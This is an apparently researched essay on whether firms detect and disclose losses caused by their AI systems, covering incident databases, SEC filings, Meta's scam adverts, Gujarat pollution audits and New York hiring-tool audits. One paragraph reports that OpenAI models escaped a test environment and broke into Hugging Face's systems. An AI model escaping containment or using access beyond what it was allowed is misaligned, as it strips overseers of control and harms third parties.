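In June 2025, researchers whom California's governor had asked for advice on AI published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release, and protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test AI models.

In September that year the governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A hotel that uses a pricing model isn't such a developer, and thousands of small overcharges over several years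 are unlikely to count as a single catastrophe.

Insurers and AI researchers have proposed broader reporting. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want the US government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. They would model the database on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to it can usually avoid a penalty, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

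A safe harbour is less attractive to a firm that has overcharged people than to a pilot who has made a mistake, because the pilot has nothing to give back. The firm in the earlier example had to repay $10 million even though the regulator waived its fine. Anonymous reporting would remove this obstacle, but the firm's customers wouldn't get refunds. It would mainly benefit customers of other firms that learned about the fault. IAL discovered its problem in a similar way, after an outside provider found the same problem at another insurer.

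Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting outside testers. Instead of reducing what a firm loses by reporting errors, this would make outsiders more likely to discover them, which would give firms more reason both to look and to report. The proposal concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, but lawmakers could extend it to people who test shops' prices, as the Instacart volunteers did.

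A broad reporting duty can make failure rates measurable. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision and the distance their cars travel. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to calculate collisions per mile. By contrast, a public database that relies on press coverage held only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and its reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. But a company can hardly miss a collision, whereas if firms had to report every overcharge, the records would include only those that someone had looked for.

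### Meta's limits on fighting scam adverts

Revenue can also affect whether a firm acts on a problem it already knows about. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, published by Reuters in November 2025, drew on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's rules forbid scam adverts, so showing one is a failure by its own standard. The advertiser pays Meta, and the users who fall for the scam bear the loss.

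According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices as a deterrent. If the estimates are accurate, about 900 of every 1,000 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and all 1,000 can continue to advertise. The high threshold also protects the 100 or so honest businesses in that group, so it doesn't prove that Meta put revenue first.

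Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting questionable advertisers was also barred from actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Unlike a certainty threshold, which balances the harm to scam victims against the harm to honest advertisers, a limit on lost revenue could stop the team from removing advertisers it knows to be fraudulent.

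The documents also show that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk, so leaving the adverts up would be profitable even if regulators were certain to find out. Unlike the firm in the earlier example, Meta did not expect to repay everyone who had lost money.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach to scams. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He disputed an internal estimate that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, calling it "rough and overly-inclusive". Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

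The Meta case suggests that better detection may achieve little if managers limit how much revenue the firm can give up to fix the problems it finds. Meta had clearly detected the general problem, so the case isn't evidence that firms overlook profitable errors.

### Why some firms report anyway

Many firms do report their errors, though some, like Australia's financial firms, do so because the law requires it. The calculation at the start of this section leaves out several other reasons to report.

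Reputation is one of them. In the example with a 20% chance of discovery and a $10 million fine, reporting would break even if exposure also cost the firm $30 million in lost business and a voluntary report cost it none. But customers may leave after a voluntary report too. If that cost the firm $2 million, exposure would have to cost it $40 million in lost business for reporting to break even. A firm that reports first may also look worse than competitors that are keeping quiet about the same error.

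Firms have more reason to report an error when someone else already knows about it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Hugging Face could have made the break-in public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. A firm faces no such pressure from a customer who doesn't know they were overcharged.

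Conscience also matters, because people decide whether to report. Some would rather repay customers than keep money that isn't theirs. But staff who feel this way need someone senior to listen. At IAL, some employees raised concerns about the pricing rule, but the issue never reached the board.

If managers don't listen, staff can go to a regulator or a journalist. Suppose each person who knows about the $10 million overcharge has a 2% chance of going outside the firm, independently of the others. If 11 people know, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. With 35 people it is just over 50%, which is enough to make reporting the cheaper option for the firm. If the only people who know are three engineers who understand the pricing model, the chance is about 6%.

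The law can improve these odds. A whistleblower who wins a case under the False Claims Act usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. But such rewards are unusual, and Angelucci and Han note that schemes offering leniency to employees who report wrongdoing are also rare. SB 53 protects certain staff at AI developers who warn of catastrophic risks, but not a hotel employee who reports that the pricing model has been adding $20 to the price of every room.

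## What incident databases and company filings record

Few laws require companies to report AI failures, so researchers rely on public databases to count them. The three main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three depend mainly on the press, so they usually miss failures that journalists don't cover.

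### Where the cases come from

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors then decide whether it describes an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AIAAIC Repository also combines public submissions with editorial review. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had sent in 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors pass on failures they read about in the news rather than looking for failures themselves.

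The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then identify incidents and "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD says the monitor probably captures only a subset of all incidents. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in cases like the Australian insurance judgments.

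In 2026, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database listed 1,460. Part of that gap comes from double counting. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage can appear as a new incident. It could count a pricing scandal once when newspapers report it, again when it goes to court and again when it settles. The monitor also omits overcharges that nobody writes about.

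For one kind of failure, Mengesha and colleagues could compare the databases with a company's own figures. They looked for conversations in which an American sought help from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using data published by OpenAI, the researchers estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

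The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble OpenAI's. But the databases could be off by a factor of thousands and also miss the trend. Matching entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of failures rose by about two thirds. Failures rose even though the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to 33% of relevant conversations, because the number of those conversations tripled. OpenAI had measured how often its models gave bad answers, but a hotel that has never checked its prices has no such figure to publish.

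### Losses that don't make the news

Some harms affect thousands of people but may be impossible for any one of them to observe, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database accepts such cases, but only after someone has spotted the pattern and written about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases, concludes that collecting incidents this way favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events".

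News coverage also changes over time. Trout and colleagues point out that growing public interest in AI brings more incidents into the AI Incident Database, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. If they are right, the number of recorded pricing errors could stay steady while the actual number rises.

Companies could fill some of these gaps from their own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect detailed data on their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse data that stays inside the company. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official responses from the organisations involved. Richards and colleagues found responses to only 48 of 962 incidents. They found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial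 responses than individual users.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics cases from AIAAIC and found that victims and the general public were the largest group of people who brought AI failures to light. Developers and the organisations using AI revealed few of them. Many of the cases involved deepfakes or misuse of personal data, which victims can recognise more easily than a price that is 5% too high, so the finding doesn't show that customers are good at finding AI errors in general.

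### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must disclose their material risks, including any from AI, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

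The researchers combined the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable systems. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after the event.

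| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Alphabet, for example, had warned investors about "harmful content" before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, so that incident counts as disclosed. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. That accident counts as undisclosed because Amazon mentioned no harm from AI in its annual reports before or after it.

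The test is lenient because a company only has to mention the type of risk. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" was enough to match an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Two language models checked 94 of the matches, and each classified 89 as cases where the filing described the harm that had occurred. But almost half of the matches relied on a general sentence like Microsoft's.

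### Whose losses reach the filings

Disclosure depended heavily on the type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctioned, gave false information or came under attack. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

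Disclosure also varied with who was harmed. Companies never disclosed the risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face, rather than the harm that other people suffer. Even when companies did disclose the risk, the relevant passages often named only the company as a possible victim. This was true for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or unreliable AI.

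Fraud fits this pattern, although the researchers had expected companies to treat it as a risk to themselves. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these, someone misused a company's AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam adverts on Facebook. The victims lost money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. But companies later added the risk to their filings for 25% of the fraud incidents they hadn't warned about, compared with 9% across all types of incident they hadn't warned about. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies start disclosing a risk once they come under pressure over it.

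Companies that built the AI system had warned of the risk in advance in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both built and used the system and 24% for those that only used it. A landlord or hotel chain that buys pricing software belongs to the last group. Companies in this group may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI.

A company's size could also affect which risks it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. One explanation the researchers offer is that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such large companies. The same would apply to many overcharges. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, repaying $10 million would cost 0.01% of that revenue.

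### Why more incidents now count as disclosed

The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of this drop seems to come from general warnings rather than greater openness. The share of companies that named any harm from AI in their filings rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of first mentions of a type of risk came within a year of the company's own incident of that type.

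Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). In another 23, they changed a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, its next filing usually repeated the old warning or reworded it without adding anything about that risk.

A smaller study found much the same. Chincholikar and Chawla's *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and examined the companies' filings for the following year. The companies specifically described four incidents (1.3%), and for three more they mentioned only a related lawsuit or investigation. Most of the seven involved a loss in the company's accounts or formal legal action, including Zillow's write-off on its houses and a loss of about $478 million that General Motors reported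 at Cruise, its self-driving car business.

Companies weren't clearly more likely to disclose incidents that caused more serious harm. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but seven disclosures in all are too few to detect even a fairly large difference.

These results are consistent with the rival explanation, that whether firms detect and report a failure depends on who bears the loss. But filings exist to inform investors, so they would mostly contain the company's own losses even if firms were equally good at detecting other people's losses.

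### What the filings can't show

Neither study separates revenue-generating uses from cost-cutting ones. The 2% figure for social system harms covers harms like disinformation and mass surveillance, not hidden overcharges. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rules, a malfunctioning pricing model would more likely count as a system failure, the group with the 67% disclosure rate. But that rate is also weak evidence about pricing, because Tesla was involved in every disclosed system failure from 2016 to 2019, and Alphabet in more than half of those since 2024.

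The studies also measure what companies disclosed, not what they detected. A company may have discovered an undisclosed incident within an hour and decided that investors wouldn't care. Every incident in the data had already become public, so the studies can't measure how long companies take to find errors that nobody else has noticed. Allmendinger and colleagues didn't observe costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company money.

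Most of the incidents (6,771 of 9,001) fall outside the filings because they involved no SEC-registered company, in part because many AI companies were private. OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Clearer rules could make filings more useful. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents to include "errors requiring widespread customer remediation". That definition would cover a failure like the Australian insurers' missing discounts, if it were large enough and involved AI. But investors would learn of the failure only after the company had found it and accepted that it had to repay customers.

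### Sorting incidents by commercial purpose

There seems to be no published count of AI incidents that separates systems meant to raise revenue from systems meant to cut costs. Several sources come close:

- A tracker run by MIT, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to classify everything in the AI Incident Database. One of its categories is the system's primary purpose, but this describes what the system does, not how a firm profits from it. The most common purpose is making deepfake videos. About half of all the incidents were intentional, so many of them weren't failures in the sense used here.
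- The OECD's monitor records the industry and the people affected. An insurer's pricing model and its claims model could have the same entry for both. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts cases into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.
- Chincholikar and Chawla have a category for "predictive scoring, pricing and eligibility decisions". It puts together the very uses that a test of the claim would need to keep apart.

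The data that Allmendinger and colleagues released are the best starting point. For each incident, they include a short description of the system's intended purpose, who suffered the harm and, where known, when it began. A researcher could add the missing information by answering five questions about each incident.

| Question | Possible answers | Rule for difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| What did the firm use the system for? | Raising revenue, cutting costs, both, neither | Judge by the firm's use, not by the technology or industry |
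| Who lost first? | The firm, a customer, another person, a public payer | Ignore later refunds, fines and lawsuits |
| Could they see the error? | Yes, only with help, no | Ask what they could tell without data from the firm or other customers |
| Who first recognised it? | Staff, an automated check, a customer, an outsider | Don't assume it was whoever made it public |
| How long did that take? | Time from the first harm to its recognition | Give the earliest and latest possible dates |

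The person who recognises a failure is often not the one who publicises it. Insurance Australia Limited reported its pricing rule to the regulator, but an outside provider had noticed the problem first. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* records who first told the public, so in cases like this it would not identify who first noticed the failure.

Dates also need care. In the data compiled by Allmendinger and colleagues, the date a database gives for an incident is typically 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days after. We can't tell from either date when anyone recognised the problem. Sometimes even the start date is unclear. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear exactly when the faulty parts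 of that algorithm came into use.

The hardest judgement is what counts as recognising a failure. Some staff at Insurance Australia Limited always knew that its rule would reduce discounts, so one researcher might conclude that the company recognised the failure immediately, and another that it took five years. A reasonable approach is to use the first date someone wrote that the system was breaking a promise, breaking the law or doing something the firm hadn't intended. Two people should code the cases independently to check that this approach works.

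If people recognise 60% of wrongful refusals within a year but only 40% of overcharges, the study would need roughly 100 cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 100 well-documented overcharges by AI systems might be difficult. The researcher would also need enough cases in which the victims could see the error to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of the system's purpose.

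### How missing cases would distort the answer

Even perfect coding would leave out the errors that nobody has found. Suppose that someone recognises half of the remaining wrongful refusals each year, but only a tenth of the remaining overcharges. On average, a refusal then stays hidden for two years and an overcharge for ten. If 100 errors of each kind begin today and a researcher collects the known cases after five years, the results are:

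| | Wrongful refusals | Overcharges |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found within five years | 97 | 41 |
| Average time to discovery among those found | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| True average time to discovery | 2 years | 10 years |

Overcharges actually stay hidden five times as long, but in the known cases they stay hidden only about 50% longer. This is because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet, so the data contain the overcharges that people found unusually quickly. Waiting longer would reduce this bias but not enough. After ten years the researcher would know of 65 overcharges, with an average delay of 4.6 years.

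Press coverage could bias the result in the opposite direction. An overcharge that lasted five years and affected 700,000 policies is more newsworthy than one that staff corrected after a week. If journalists mostly report the long-running cases, the databases will overstate how long overcharges take to discover. They will do the same for wrongful refusals, and nobody knows which kind of error is distorted more.

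Researchers sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one database has 60 overcharges, another has 50, and 30 appear in both, the first contains 60% of the second's cases. If it also contains 60% of all overcharges, there are 100 in total. But this works only if the lists are independent, and these databases draw on much of the same news coverage. If journalists never learned of another 400 overcharges, the estimate would still be 100. A list from a different kind of source, such as refunds ordered by regulators, would be a better comparison, though it would also omit overcharges that nobody has recognised.

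## Who pays the auditor, and what the audit covers

Press reports and company filings contain only failures that someone has already recognised. An auditor can find others by checking a random sample of transactions. How well this works depends on what the audit tests and whether the auditor can report bad news without losing business.

### When the client chooses the auditor

The audited firm usually picks the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, and an auditor known to be lenient may attract new ones.

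Suppose an auditor expects to make $90,000 in profit from a client over the next few years, then finds that the client's pricing model has overcharged customers. If the auditor reports this, there is a 50% chance that the client hires someone else, so reporting it costs the auditor $45,000 on average. If the auditor leaves it out, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and the auditor loses $500,000 of other business, which is an average cost of $25,000. An auditor who cares only about money will therefore leave it out.

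A regulator can change both sides of this calculation. If it assigns the auditor and the client can't dismiss them, the auditor loses nothing by being honest. If it re-checks a random fifth of all audits and always notices the omission, an auditor who stays silent loses at least $100,000 on average.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

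Factories hired their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

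The researchers studied 473 factories around two cities and randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
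- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but these backchecks found that only 41% did. The auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. They also failed to identify some very clean factories, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

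Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator punished extreme readings more harshly. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings below 1.5 times the limit, but in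 more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extreme readings affect it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the four changes were jointly effective, but not how much each contributed. To test every combination, the researchers would have had to split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too small for useful estimates.

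Some of the changes also depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still not measure anything. Factories that chose their own auditors could keep looking for a lenient one, even if a central fund paid the bill.

Of the changes to the audit system, paying auditors for accuracy has the most separate evidence. When that pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to their earlier trend, while the levels reported for other factories stayed flat. But the researchers had shown each auditor how the pay formula would apply to their first-year readings, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning how inaccurate they had been. A government that copied only the central fund or only the backchecks couldn't count on the same results.

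### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

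In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence that they were following the law and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

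The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can stay outside the law by having managers play the main part in decisions. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, some employers stopped using the tools. Landlords could make a similar argument about rent-setting software, since their staff can change the rents it recommends. A law on pricing audits would be harder to avoid if it covered any software that recommends a price, regardless of how often staff follow the recommendation.

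Employers, like firms with hidden overcharges, also have an incentive not to look for failures. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports published by early November 2024. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's (40% / 50%), or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

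More than half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors paid by employers did sometimes report unfavorable results. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.21 if it selected them all. Under the worst assumptions about missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

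About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random. Random scores make every group look about equal, whatever the tool does. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Under a similar rule for pricing software, a hotel chain could publish an audit of its supplier's product that used only data from other hotels.

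*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the law's data requirements and metrics. They work for an auditing company that has built software for these audits, so they could gain from stricter rules.

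### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

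The department relied on complaints to find violations, but many complaints probably never reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. Gujarat's regulator also lacked information it trusted before the experiment. It thought the audits were too inaccurate to use, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

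The New York department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a division for data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The City Council has also banned personalised pricing. A bill introduced in November 2026 would make it easier for the department to act on a "gross disparity" between what customers pay and what they receive. WilmerHale advises companies to list their pricing models that use personal data, but such a list would leave out a model that overcharges every customer by the same amount.

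### Paying for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that when leading AI developers are audited, the auditor's pay shouldn't depend on the results. It says this isn't enough to make the auditor independent, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. It recommends moving away from direct payment by the audited company before the industry grows much larger, and says lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company.

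AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be sceptical, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The auditor in the earlier example would still lose $45,000 on average by reporting the overcharge.

An auditor's access to information can matter as much as who pays for the audit. A pollution auditor can take a sample from a chimney, but an AI auditor needs the firm's records and perhaps the model itself. *Null Compliance* notes that employers in New York usually lease their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can directly examine the supplier's model and training data. A government that assigns auditors to pricing systems will also have to give them a right to the data.

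### What to test in a revenue system

An audit that aims to find overcharges has to compare the firm's behaviour with something other than its revenue. For prices, the auditor can take a random sample of sales and compare what each customer paid with what they should have paid. That calculation has to start from what the firm promised, not from its pricing rules. If an auditor had used Insurance Australia Limited's rule to recalculate its premiums, every price would have looked correct. To find the overcharges, the auditor would have had to work out the starting price without the rule, then apply the promised discount.

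This test doesn't help if the firm never promised a particular price. To find the omitted-rival error, the auditor needs a randomised price experiment and may have to ask the firm to run one.

When a firm uses AI to score sales leads, it doesn't learn whether the leads it rejected would have bought, a problem known as selective labels. To find out, staff have to call a random sample of the rejected leads. The auditor should then group the results by region and by how the firm obtained the lead.

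An auditor of AI sales agents can read a random sample of their conversations and compare each claim with the product's description. If 2% of conversations contain a false claim, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such conversation. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 conversations. The auditor can also repeat some negotiations with a second model, as in Project Deal, to catch bad deals that involve no false claims.

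The auditor should choose all these samples without knowing who gained from an error, and should report overcharges and undercharges separately. Suppose 1,000 sales include 30 overcharges and 30 undercharges of $20 each. The net error is zero, but 30 customers have paid a total of $600 too much. A one-way review, which looks only for lost revenue, would find only the 30 undercharges.

Two common types of audit would miss many of these errors. An accuracy audit compares a model's predictions with what happened. A financial statement audit checks whether the accounts give a fair picture of the firm's finances.

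| Error | Accuracy audit | Audit of financial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Customers don't get a promised discount | Misses it if the model still predicts sales correctly | Usually misses it, because customers did pay the recorded price |
| A pricing model ignores competitors | Can miss it, because sales may match the forecast | Misses it, because the sales are real |
| A model ranks good leads too low | Misses it unless staff called some of those leads | Misses it, because there is no sale to record |
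| An AI agent makes false claims | Misses it if the agent closes as many deals as predicted | May find it after refunds or lawsuits |
| A model overpays for houses | Finds it when sale prices fall short of predictions | Finds it when the houses are worth less than they cost |

The firm bears the loss only in the third and fifth rows, at least at first, and both types of audit catch the fifth.

Backchecks could work better for prices than for pollution, because a factory's emissions can change between two visits while an old invoice stays the same. Suppose an auditor examines 500 invoices and leaves ten overcharges out of the report. If a second auditor re-checks a random 100 of the 500, that sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. Backchecks like this require good records, which some of the Australian insurers lacked.

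### Reputation, liability and cost

Auditors may be honest even when clients pay them, because their reports are worth little if nobody believes them. The auditor in the earlier example had $500,000 of other business at risk. With $900,000 at risk, it would break even on reporting the overcharge, and a large audit firm has far more than that to lose.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the researchers who ran the Gujarat experiment, offers some support for this argument. They measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom factories had hired for themselves. Fifteen of them reported too little pollution on average, but some were close to the truth. An auditor a quarter of the way from the top of the accuracy ranking earned about 12% more per audit than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, and the more accurate auditor's clients faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues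 suggest that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

With only 17 auditors, the difference in pay could easily be due to chance. Reputation also hadn't stopped false reports from becoming common. The regulator's head told the researchers that the regulator knew which auditors were good, and reputation may have helped only because of this. Hotel guests, by contrast, are unlikely to know who audits the hotel's pricing model.

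Fear of lawsuits can also lead firms to commission honest audits, but it can discourage them from reporting what they find. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers run a "privileged" review of their bias audits, which the firm can usually keep confidential. A firm could use a private review to correct its prices quietly, without refunding anyone. *Null Compliance* notes that employers who post their audits may expose themselves to discrimination claims, and that no federal safe harbour protects them.

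Independent audits also cost more. In Gujarat, the central fund paid nearly twice the usual fee, and the colleges' visits cost extra. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory in total, including new pollution controls, and produced $7,300 in benefits. They call these estimates "far from definitive".

Random assignment could also waste expertise if the auditor changes every year, since an auditor may need months to understand a complicated pricing system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business. There may also be few qualified auditors to choose from. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors in New York's hiring audits, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. With so few available, a regulator might have to assign a specialist in hiring software to audit hotel prices.

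### How pricing differs from pollution and hiring

A New York-style hiring audit compares groups of people, so it would miss an error that affects all groups equally. If a pricing model overcharges all its customers by 5%, men and women pay the same, and the impact ratio is 1. New York's audits also count whom a tool selected without checking whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. A similar audit of a lead-scoring model could show that it treats men and women equally even if it overlooks good customers of both sexes.

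The city's problems with scope, pooled data and weak enforcement are more likely to carry over to pricing, because they came from how the law works and had little to do with hiring.

The Gujarat results may be harder to repeat in audits of prices. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two people with the same equipment could check it. Price auditors often have no such standard and may disagree about what a customer should have paid. Gujarat's regulator also had strong powers, and in the year before the experiment it cut off electricity or another utility at about 10% of the factories. A truthful report of an overcharge would give a firm less reason to change if the likely penalty were small or nonexistent.

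The Gujarat factories were small or medium-sized, and the experiment lasted only two years. A multinational company might still influence an assigned auditor, for example by offering consulting work later. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat the benefits could shrink if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.
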